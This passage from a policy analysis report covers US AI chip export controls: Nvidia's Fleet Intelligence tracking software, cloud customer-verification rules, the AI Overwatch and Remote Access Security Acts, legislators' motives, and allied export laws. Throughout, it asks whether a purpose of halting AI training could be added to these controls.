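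Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. When Nvidia released the service in May 2026, it explained that the agent sends readings to a cloud service Nvidia runs, including each processor's power use, temperature, errors and how hard it is working. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* also lists details of the machine's hardware, network and software versions among the data sent. On the newest chips, Blackwell and its successor Vera Rubin, the agent also runs a daily integrity check. The chip signs a record of its own configuration, and Nvidia's servers compare it with a reference copy. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H200, doesn't support this check.

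How the software establishes location is less clear. In 2025, Nvidia's official described timing the replies, but the user guide describes no timing check and has customers sort their own machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. A customer who smuggles chips could choose a false zone, so the zones are weak evidence of location. The November announcement doesn't explain what evidence an auditor would see.

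The customer's staff read the data through accounts that their administrator approves, and the service keeps it for 365 days unless they change the setting. Nvidia holds the data on its servers and collects anonymous fault signals from all users. Nvidia says BIS receives evidence through audits, and the announcement mentions no direct feed to the government. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes a larger role for the company, reporting that Nvidia itself could verify locations during BIS inspections.

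Nothing in Nvidia's documents suggests that the agent can disable a chip. It reads data and doesn't change the machine's settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that outsiders can check. The November announcement did not repeat the promise about kill switches. NVIDIA's *Usage* documents a single command that customers can use to remove a machine from the service, after which the machine sends no more data. Nvidia could treat the missing data as a warning, but TechRadar notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for failing to comply.

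### Whether a halt purpose would reopen the dispute

Nvidia has changed its position, but only in part. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper carrying Reuters, called the announcement a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls. It came in the week when Huang was due before Congress. Nvidia chose its own software and applied it to one class of customer. The Semiconductor Industry Association does not appear to have withdrawn its objection to a legal mandate, so the announcement is better read as one company under pressure accepting tracking than as the industry accepting it.

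Buyers' acceptance also looks conditional. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois company that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his firm would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval for chips. He also worried that the new rules were "vilifying an entire region". His reasoning matches the bargain in Huizenga's amendment, in which buyers accept tracking in exchange for easier access to chips. A halt purpose would offer buyers nothing in return and would add the risk that chips they had paid for would one day have to stop.

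Adding a halt purpose would also weaken the assurance Nvidia has relied on. The company can tell a worried customer that the software looks for smuggled chips and can't switch anything off. If the same export rule also provided for halting AI training, the customer would reasonably ask how the United States meant to enforce a halt. Nvidia could still answer truthfully about its current chips, but it couldn't vouch for the next generation.

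The closest evidence of how companies would react is their response to a smaller step, checking what a chip is computing as well as where it is. A training halt would need some check of this kind. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the latest version of the bill raised the possibility of such "workload verification methods". ITI had already argued that allies were growing wary of American technology, and it opposed the bill on other grounds too, so the complaint doesn't show that a supporter was lost. But ITI introduced the point with "to make matters worse", which shows that the companies distinguish between locating a chip and checking what it computes, and that they resist the checking more.

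Legislators have been calmer. The bill's first version allowed officials to study further mechanisms, and its sponsors later won a unanimous committee vote on a different text. Nobody in that debate had to defend a switch for use against American companies, so the record suggests only that members will tolerate a vague possibility of further controls when the stated target is smuggling to China.

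### Whether tracking would be enough without a switch

People who want the option to halt AI later could avoid much of this dispute by giving up remote disabling. A government that knows where the large clusters are can order the owners to stop, or it can cut off the electricity or send inspectors. It could do this at home under a separate law and rely on partner governments to do it elsewhere. An off-switch would help most in places no cooperative government controls, but a stop command would not reach chips kept offline there. Only chips that need regular permission to run would solve this problem, and customers have most reason to fear that design.

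This is a good argument about disabling, but it assumes better tracking than anyone has yet adopted. Barnett wants always-on tracking, but the bill would accept inventories, and Nvidia's customers can turn its software off. Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 processors, about as many as a single very large training run may use and only a sixth of the number of H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong. The new requirement also leaves out data centres in the United States, where most AI chips are.

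Tracking also provides little information about what the chips are doing. Fleet Intelligence records power use and activity, and thousands of processors running together at full capacity for weeks might indicate a training run, but serving a popular model to millions of users could look much the same. An off-switch wouldn't help with this, since officials would still have to know which cluster to switch off. It also wouldn't find chips that tracking had failed to locate.

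Halt advocates would therefore give up fairly little by ruling out remote disabling. A clause in the Chip Security Act forbidding the Commerce Department to require it would give foreign buyers a stronger assurance than Nvidia's word. Such a clause would be less convincing in an export rule that also had a halt purpose. A separate law could place the duty to stop on the people who run data centres, without imposing requirements on the chips.

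Using the controls for a halt without saying so would avoid a fight over the text, but it could mislead Nvidia's customers. Foreign cloud companies are installing its software to show that they have not passed chips to China. By default, the service keeps a year of their activity records, which could later help a government decide whose training to stop. Customers who learned this afterwards might well conclude that the Chinese regulator had been right to ask.

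## What cloud companies accept when they must identify customers

The US government can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it. A developer in Shanghai can rent time on a processor in Malaysia, and the company that owns the data centre may know little more about that customer than an email address and a payment method. Since 2021, the government has tried several ways to make cloud companies find out more. Each attempt was a response to foreign hackers or to China, so the companies' complaints are only indirect evidence of how they would react to a halt purpose.

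### The January 2024 proposal

On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules that would make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement that they report foreign customers who train certain large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed both requirements in one rule. Its main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions in response to a threat from abroad. The chip controls rest on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act.

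BIS was mainly worried about hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records. Many rent through foreign resellers that may not know who their customers are. BIS also feared that hackers could rent enough computing power to train AI models that would automate their attacks.

Under the proposal, providers would collect each customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would collect the same details for anyone who owned at least a quarter of the customer or had substantial control over it. They would have to verify these identities only for foreigners, and would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last active. Each provider could design its own checks but would have to certify them to BIS every year. BIS left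 out national identification numbers because public feedback persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

A provider would also have to report when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and disclose the existence of the training run. BIS would set the technical conditions for such a model, possibly including an amount of computing, and update them as technology changed. Awareness of a high probability would count as knowledge, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring the signs.

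Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. The customer checks came from Trump's own 2021 order, but BIS does not appear to have finalized those either. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would have little point if reporting were already compulsory. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need to do the right thing", which suggests he thought fear of liability was discouraging them from reporting.

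### What the companies objected to

The 2024 proposal summarises 21 comments that Commerce received after it asked, in September 2021, how to carry out Trump's order. The summary doesn't name the commenters, so readers can't tell where Amazon or Microsoft differed from a small reseller. The comments also predate the idea of reporting training runs by two years, so they are evidence only about identity checks.

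Commenters generally supported requiring providers to verify prospective customers, and many also supported record-keeping duties. But most expected substantial compliance costs, and they reported that providers did not all collect the same customer data. They asked for rules that each provider could adapt to its own risks, and BIS largely agreed. BIS estimated that the rule would directly affect about 25 providers, or as many as 1,837 companies if every American telecommunications reseller also sold cloud services.

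The privacy comments were more varied. Some commenters wanted assurance that the checks would comply with European and Californian data-protection law. Others wanted the government to use the rule to regain access to internet domain records that had become harder to obtain since Europe's law took effect. BIS replied that it had tried to keep the proposal consistent with national and international obligations.

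Commenters disagreed about which companies to cover. Some argued that Trump's order did not extend to the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, and BIS left the subsidiaries out. Some also wanted to exclude companies that sell finished software or development platforms but don't rent out raw computing power. Many others asked BIS to define providers as broadly as possible, to catch more hackers.

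The sharpest commercial complaint was about the Commerce Secretary's power, under Trump's order, to prohibit or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a whole country, if they were using American cloud services for attacks. Some commenters said the threat of such restrictions "will result in lost U.S. business", because foreign customers could move to providers elsewhere. Others doubted that identity checks would work against hackers who know how to avoid them.

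BIS eased the complaints about cost and privacy by adjusting the procedure, but procedural changes could not ease cloud companies' fear of losing customers, because that fear comes from the power to cut customers off.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Export controls developed around things that cross borders. For years BIS advised companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

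The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap. It would let Commerce require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment if the department decided that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0 and the House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act* by Introl, a data-centre vendor. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* gives the House vote as 369 to 22.

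Members were voting on this bill alone, so the tally is fair evidence of support. The Senate has not passed it. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Republican chairmen of three House committees urged Congress in mid-November to pass four chip bills immediately. But the Remote Access Security Act is not among the three bills that Eastland named in early December as cleared for the defence package. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

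The Act would also be useful to someone planning a halt without saying so. A future administration could decide that a foreign company's training run posed a serious risk because the resulting model would be dangerous, whoever controlled it. Supporters of the bill have talked about China, but the text would not require Commerce to act for the same reasons. The Act would not help with American customers, though, because it concerns foreign access.

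### The November rule and Nvidia's warnings

BIS issued its November rule on foreign data centres and chip shipments to Southeast Asia and Brazil before the Senate acted. It dated the announcement 15 November 2026, although The Standard gives the 17th. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says exporters to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they deal only with approved companies.

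The rule's legal footing is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed the extra authority, and then issued the rule without it. BIS now says that supplying computing power to Chinese firms in this way has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies that relied on the agency's earlier advice have reason to be wary of any new purpose whose limits BIS could later reinterpret.

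Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its* (2026), which credits Gizmodo. In July, Nvidia said "the proposal" could have "a material impact on our business", The Standard reports, but it is unclear whether the company meant the bill or an early version of the rule. CNBC reported that Nvidia had also told chip buyers in recent months that the bill could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access*, 2026).

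Nvidia was already adapting. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia would refuse to sell to companies that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms. On 30 November, after the scandal over its chief executive, Nvidia said it was applying the new remote-access rule worldwide and supported legislation to give the rule a legal basis, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730's *英偉達：擴大國安和出口管制合規計劃 作出三項人事調整*. Several congressional committees were investigating Nvidia, so it had little room to say anything else. But a clear statute would also protect it from reversals like the one BIS had just made.

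The change was harder on the data centres. Those that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese firms have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence to continue. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries the rule covers, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports*. An unnamed cloud executive complained of "sheer chaos in the region" and said nobody knew how to apply. This is one person's complaint about the procedure, and we don't know what they thought of the rule's aim.

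### What a halt purpose would add to customer checks

**Domestic customers.** A halt would have to cover American developers, who train many of the most capable models. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to collect basic details from American customers but not to verify their identities. Extending verification to them would greatly strengthen the objection that the rule covers too much. Commenters had already said that covering American companies' foreign subsidiaries went beyond Trump's order, which was aimed at foreign hackers, and an American developer training a model in Virginia is much further from that aim. The emergency law behind the order also depends on a threat from abroad, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

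Adding a halt purpose would hardly change the cost objection, because a halt concerns customers who rent thousands of chips at a time, and a provider presumably knows such customers from negotiating their contracts. The doubt that identity checks would stop clever hackers would also matter little, since someone who can open a small account under a false name would find it far harder to rent 10,000 chips that way.

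**Live reporting of large training runs.** Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have learned that a foreign customer's run existed. To stop a run, officials would need to know about it early and keep watching it. Cloud companies are badly placed to monitor runs because, in the kind of service the proposal covered, they run the hardware while the customer controls the operating system and the programs. The provider can see how many chips are busy but not necessarily what they are computing, so either the customer would have to declare its runs or the provider would have to inspect them.

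Live reporting would make privacy a much more serious objection. The 2021 comments were mostly about personal data, but live reporting could expose an AI developer's methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. ITI's complaint about workload checks on chips is an early sign of this concern. Live reporting would also raise costs, but only for the few companies that own very large clusters. It would not change the paperwork for small accounts or settle whether foreign subsidiaries count as American providers.

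The November rule moves some way in this direction. A foreign data centre has to know how much computing it supplies to Chinese firms, counted across linked sites. Tang and Tran describe restrictions on remote access as a shift towards managing how computing power is accumulated and used over time. But a data centre can comply by counting the chips it rents to certain companies, without knowing what they are training.

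Under the 2024 proposal, identity checks would already have led cloud providers to cut off some customers. A provider would have had to say when it would close the account of a customer it could not identify, and to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days of evidence that the reseller wasn't doing its checks. The Commerce Secretary could also have barred foreign customers after an investigation, with the decision taking effect 30 days after publication. The Secretary would have had to consider whether the measure put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage.

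All of these powers applied to customers who had hidden their identities or whose services were linked to attacks. In a halt, the provider would cut off a customer it knew, one that paid its bills and had acted lawfully until the order came. A thirty-day delay could let much of a training run continue. A provider that stopped the run at once might face a claim for breach of contract unless the law protected it. BIS had already asked for comments on the contractual difficulties of dropping resellers.

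This duty would greatly increase the fear of lost business. A developer choosing where to train would have a reason to avoid any provider that might have to stop its training run midway, and could buy its own chips instead. The duty would not strengthen the privacy objection, because a provider needs no more information to end a service than to report it. However, a provider must know who its users are to cut off only some of them, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality when a government order took two of its models offline in June 2026.

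### Whether one rule for every provider would help

Cloud companies might accept a duty to cut customers off if their competitors had the same duty. A provider loses business by refusing a customer mainly when another provider will take that customer. The commenters who predicted lost business were worried about foreign competitors, and the 2024 proposal does not, on its face, apply to non-American providers (JD Supra, 2024).

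The evidence that companies want equal treatment is mixed. Some commenters opposed any exemptions, but they argued that exemptions would defeat the order's purpose, not that they would be unfair. Others hoped to earn exemptions by following good security practice. Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act's priority for American buyers. The November rule also favours American companies through its exception for US-headquartered buyers, though exporters must report those transactions. Cloud companies may prefer a rule that gives them an advantage to one that treats everyone alike.

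The United States could get close to equal treatment abroad because most providers need American chips. The November rule already uses that dependence to set conditions for data centres anywhere in the world. A halt rule could do the same, but it would work less well as Chinese chips improved. Allied governments would also have to accept American control over how their companies use hardware they already own.

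Treating domestic companies equally is harder. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also train their own models. If the duty to halt training applied only to cloud customers, these companies could cut off a competitor's training run while continuing their own, and a developer with its own data centre would escape the rule. Covering everyone who owns a large cluster would remove that unfairness, but the cloud companies would then have their own research to protect as well as their cloud business.

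## Legislators who back chip controls in order to stay ahead of China

Chipmakers and cloud companies resist the controls mainly because they lose business. The legislators who write the controls have already accepted those losses, so their support depends on whether the controls still serve the aims they voted for. Several restated those aims in November and December 2026, when a spy scandal at Nvidia helped three chip bills reach the annual defence package.

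### What the sponsors want from the controls

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. In December 2025 they and four colleagues introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have required the government to refuse export licences, for at least 30 months, for any chip more powerful than those it already allowed. Ricketts said the United States was ahead of China in AI "due in large part to our dominance of global compute power", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Coons wanted the next generation of models to be "built at home by American companies".

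Mast, the Republican who wrote the House version of the AI Overwatch Act, backs chip controls for military reasons. When his committee took up the bill in January 2026, he said that Huang could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for video games. "It is about the future of military warfare," he said (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

Banks has tried both to keep the US ahead and to deny China advanced chips. His GAIN AI Act would have helped American companies stay ahead by putting American buyers first. In November 2026 he and Warren, who sponsor the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, said in a joint statement that they wanted to "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

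Feith (2026) made the fullest case for the bills in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the senators on 11 June that computing power would probably decide the contest because China already had the engineers, energy and state support. He said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

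Feith thought the United States was letting this lead slip away. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle figure, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's computing power. To keep the lead, he asked Congress to deny China the chips, cloud access, chipmaking tools and stolen models "it needs to overtake us". Warren's public argument is about China's army and does not depend on wanting the United States to stay ahead.

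### Where a halt would clash with these aims

A ban on training runs above a set size would take away most of the value of a lead in chips. American companies could no longer use their extra chips to train larger models than their rivals. Chinese companies below the limit could keep improving until they reached it, and the two sides would then be level. Chinese companies have already reached the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The United States would still have more chips for running models, which matters to businesses and armies, but Coons's goal of having the best new models built at home would have no meaning.

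A lead could also make a pause easier. A country two years ahead could stop for one year and still be ahead. A legislator who saw the lead this way could support both the controls and a temporary halt. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, seemed to reject that view at the December hearing. "Sitting this race out is not an option," he said, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

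A halt fits the aim of denial much better. If Chinese companies cannot train larger models, they cannot supply the army with them, and both purposes need the same enforcement against smugglers and foreign data centres that rent to Chinese firms. Feith thinks controls on chipmaking machines may matter most, because finished chips give China computing power today while the machines would let it make its own chips. Barnett's proposed preparations for a halt would restrict the same machines.

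Mast worries about AI in warfare because he wants to keep China's forces from having what American forces have, and a halt would stop both countries from improving it. A halt that covered China would also need China's agreement, and China might well demand an end to the controls in return. Support for the controls has grown with distrust of China, while a treaty to halt training would require enough trust for each side to accept the other's inspectors. If relations improved enough to make the treaty possible, the controls could lose some votes.

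In his testimony, Feith listed several objections that "come up often", including that export controls are inconsistent with light-touch regulation of AI at home. He answered that free enterprise has never required selling the most sensitive technology to hostile powers, and that America would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. That answer works only while the controls apply to foreigners. If Congress wrote a halt purpose into them, the same rules would restrain American developers, and a legislator who wanted light regulation at home would have to choose between that and supporting the controls.

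### What the AI Overwatch Act would do

The version that Mast's committee approved in January would require a licence to export chips above a certain strength, and would bar the government from allowing sales to countries of concern above a second, higher level. Congress could stop a licence by passing a joint resolution, but if the president vetoed it, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

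The version of the bill that congressional leaders accepted in December would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, Eastland reported for Bloomberg. That is six months shorter than in the January text. For other advanced chips, such as the H200, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence, according to Faisal. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, a provision McCormick backed. Feith says it would speed up exports to allies and trusted partners.

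These details come from reporters' accounts. When Eastland and Faisal wrote in early December, leaders had not released the final text of the defence package but expected to do so within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it.

The bar's 18-month term suits a race better than it suits a halt. If the term begins when the package becomes law around the end of 2026, it could lapse in mid-2028, when Nvidia will probably have replaced even its current Vera Rubin chips. China would get Blackwells late, but perhaps in large numbers. To prevent the biggest training runs altogether, the bar would have to last as long as officials thought the runs were dangerous.

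The 30-day review would be more useful to someone who wanted to use chip controls to halt AI development without saying so. Members of Congress do not have to give a reason for voting to block a sale, so a majority that had come to fear advanced AI could block sales for that reason while talking about China. But the review would only slow the arrival of new chips in a few countries. It wouldn't stop training on chips those countries already have, or training by American companies at home.

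### How three chip bills reached the defence package

The bills had support well before the scandal. Mast's committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, and later backed the Chip Security Act unanimously. The Senate's draft of the defence bill already contained both, along with the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. But the Senate's 2025 bill had also contained the GAIN AI Act, which leaders dropped during the final negotiations. In late September, Nvidia and its rival AMD asked the Trump administration to press Congress to remove the chip provisions, especially the AI Overwatch Act, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

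Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after news of his extramarital affairs. One was with Alice Huang (no relation), then an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips. American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and they suspect Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, China denies that she is a spy, and Jensen Huang says he never believed she was one.

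On the day Huang resigned, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters there was "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting China's access to advanced chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune, also a Republican, called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Democratic leaders agreed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker in January, said he strongly supported the Senate's chip provisions and would work to keep them.

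The Democrats had just won control of both chambers, which they will take over in January 2027. The Business Times column argues that this gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms themselves while they still could. This is plausible, but it is a columnist's interpretation, and Democratic leaders wanted the same three bills, so the Republicans were not acting to prevent a different policy.

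The White House had also changed its behaviour. In January its adviser David Sacks publicly opposed Mast's bill, though Mast said even then that his revised text drew on "technical assistance" from the administration. In November, Mast said the White House had added provisions on foreign data centres. Trump had not endorsed the bills, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that no further limits on older chips were needed and that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

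The day before Bessent's interview, Mast's committee had published figures that made his position harder to defend. By May 2026, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200-class chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese-linked companies, about a quarter of what the two had requested. The approved buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000, both of which the Pentagon links to China's military. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, and Nvidia called its shipments limited and legal.

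On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Scott gave the bills the last approval they needed. They had got past the stage at which leaders dropped the GAIN AI Act.

The scandal was probably the main difference between the two years. Owen Tedford, an analyst at Beacon Research, saw a clear rise in momentum after it, according to a Financial Times report carried by Hindustan Times. Banks, Warren and Ricketts all cited it when they called for their bills to pass. In March, prosecutors had also charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a large Nvidia customer, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers to China, which may have hardened some legislators' views before they had heard of Alice Huang. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package, but the scandal had made a few leaders more willing to keep the bills in it, and the GAIN AI Act had lacked that support.

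### Huang's new position and how senators received it

Reports from November differ on who runs Nvidia because the chief executive changed twice. When Huang resigned, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. On 17 November the board's chairman told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. According to TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit*, the board reinstated him six days later, after Trump had publicly backed his return and senior officials had assured the directors that he posed no national security risk. Huang was chief executive when he testified.

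At the hearing Huang accepted points that Nvidia had recently resisted. "America should have the most advanced, first and most," he told Banks, according to IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first*. He wanted to sell older generations around the world. He admitted in public for the first time that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips to China, and said industry and government would have to work together to stop it. When Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked whether the Pentagon should decide when a chip is old enough to export, Huang said he would support whatever policy the government set, but added that there were always trade-offs.

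Huang's rule would still leave Nvidia and the sponsors far apart. Nvidia is now selling Vera Rubin, so Blackwell is arguably already an "older generation", and the AI Overwatch Act would bar those chips. Huang did not say he wanted to sell Blackwells to China, but a rule tied to Nvidia's release schedule would let the company make more chips exportable by launching new ones.

Banks did not believe him and asked why Nvidia had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required roughly what Huang was now recommending. Huang replied that he did not know the details of the bill. A year earlier he had told reporters that the bill was "even more detrimental to the United States than the AI diffusion act", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican,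 said it was "totally unacceptable" if he still wanted his products to reach America's adversaries. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, asked whether the United States should sell China nuclear missiles as well.

Nvidia had lobbied against the bills as recently as September, so the senators had reason to be suspicious. They also disagree with Huang about what the controls do. In written remarks described in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he argued that a complete ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American controls. He thinks Beijing would pursue its own chips whatever Washington did, and that the controls deny it time, tools and know-how.

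His testimony is weak evidence about a halt purpose. He was trying to keep his job, and everything he accepted still lets Nvidia sell its newest chips without limit to American customers, whom a halt would restrict.

### Sponsors who also want to restrain AI at home

Reuters, Eastland and The Korea Times all attribute the progress of the 2026 bills to the scandal, smuggling and rivalry with China. None of them credits AI safety or its advocates, although safety advocates had been visible in the fight over the GAIN AI Act and the CAIS Action Fund supported the Chip Security Act.

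Feith did express fear of powerful AI in his testimony. He called Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, a "warning" of how powerful such tools may become, and he expected similar moments in biology. Many people who want a halt would agree with both statements. But Feith concluded that America should keep this technology from China while innovating "aggressively at home". That would not reassure someone who thinks an American model could itself cause a catastrophe. A halt advocate who tried to win over Feith's side by describing the dangers would be telling them what they already accept, and would still have to persuade them that the technology could be dangerous even in American hands.

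Warren comes closest to supporting both aims. In her opening statement on 3 December she said, "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence," and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. She did not mention a halt, and the phrase could cover much milder rules. She then set the subject aside, saying that whatever people thought of AI regulation in general, nobody wanted to help China's military. She and Banks can sponsor the same bill because it does not require them to agree about AI companies at home, whereas adding a halt purpose would.

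Scott, who spoke just before her, said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". He wants American companies to lead and did not call for limits on how far they go. He had the power to keep the chip bills out of the package, but he let them in on the understanding that they would help win that race. When Democrats take over the Senate in January, Warren, as the committee's senior Democrat, would be in line to replace him as chair. The committee would then be more receptive to a proposal for restraint, but the proposal would still need Republican votes because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

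A bill adding a halt purpose would also need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. In September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, but he has also said repeatedly that China should not have Blackwells. During the December hearing he posted a defence of Huang, saying the country had nearly had "a complete Market Collapse" a few weeks before, as quoted in WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia's shares had lost more than $1.3 trillion in value over the previous month, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. A halt would threaten demand for the company's most profitable chips, and Trump, who blamed a scandal for nearly causing a market collapse, would have an obvious reason to oppose it.

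## Why allied governments tie their chip controls to military security

Congress and the president can decide what American companies sell, but those companies don't make everything China needs to produce its own AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and companies in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dominate other parts of the supply chain. These companies' home governments have their own export laws. Ministers there have mostly defended their chip controls as a way to keep sensitive technology out of military use, and they usually avoid naming China. A halt purpose would give them a quite different aim to defend.

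### What the allies contribute

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's leading chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory used with them. Tokyo Electron and other Japanese companies build machines that lay thin films of material on a silicon wafer and cut patterns into them. ASML's machines print the patterns with light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and an older type uses deep ultraviolet (DUV).

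The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so Chinese chipmakers have bought less advanced DUV machines from allied countries instead. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 of them, more than double the number at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses them to make AI processors for Huawei, but the lack of EUV machines keeps output low. Industry insiders reckon that only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent.

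In 2022 a US official told Reuters that the new US chip controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", as quoted in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. The Netherlands and Japan announced matching rules in March 2023, but Japan did not enforce its rules until July and the Netherlands until September. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment in the meantime. In June and July 2023 China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

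Gaps remained after the allied rules took effect. American engineers may not service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese engineers may, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. South Korea and Taiwan restrict their companies partly through other laws. South Korea has used an industrial-secrets act to block technology transfers to China, and Taiwan limits what its citizens and firms may do for Chinese chipmakers.

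A halt would depend on allied governments even more than the present controls do. Barnett's plan to keep chip production in a few monitored factories would fail if ASML or Tokyo Electron helped China build a full supply chain of its own. An agreement to limit the supply of new chips to American companies would also depend on Taiwan.

### What purpose each law allows

Most allied export law grew out of agreements to limit the spread of weapons. The broadest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and on "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Its founding document says it will "not be directed against any state or group of states". Members add items by consensus, which can take up to three years, and Russia, a member, can block additions. The Netherlands and Japan therefore used national powers to control chipmaking machines.

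In June 2023, the Dutch government cited Article 9 of the European Union's dual-use regulation when it began requiring licences for more chipmaking machines. Article 9 lets a member state control goods that are not on the EU's common list for reasons of public security, including preventing terrorism, or for human rights considerations.

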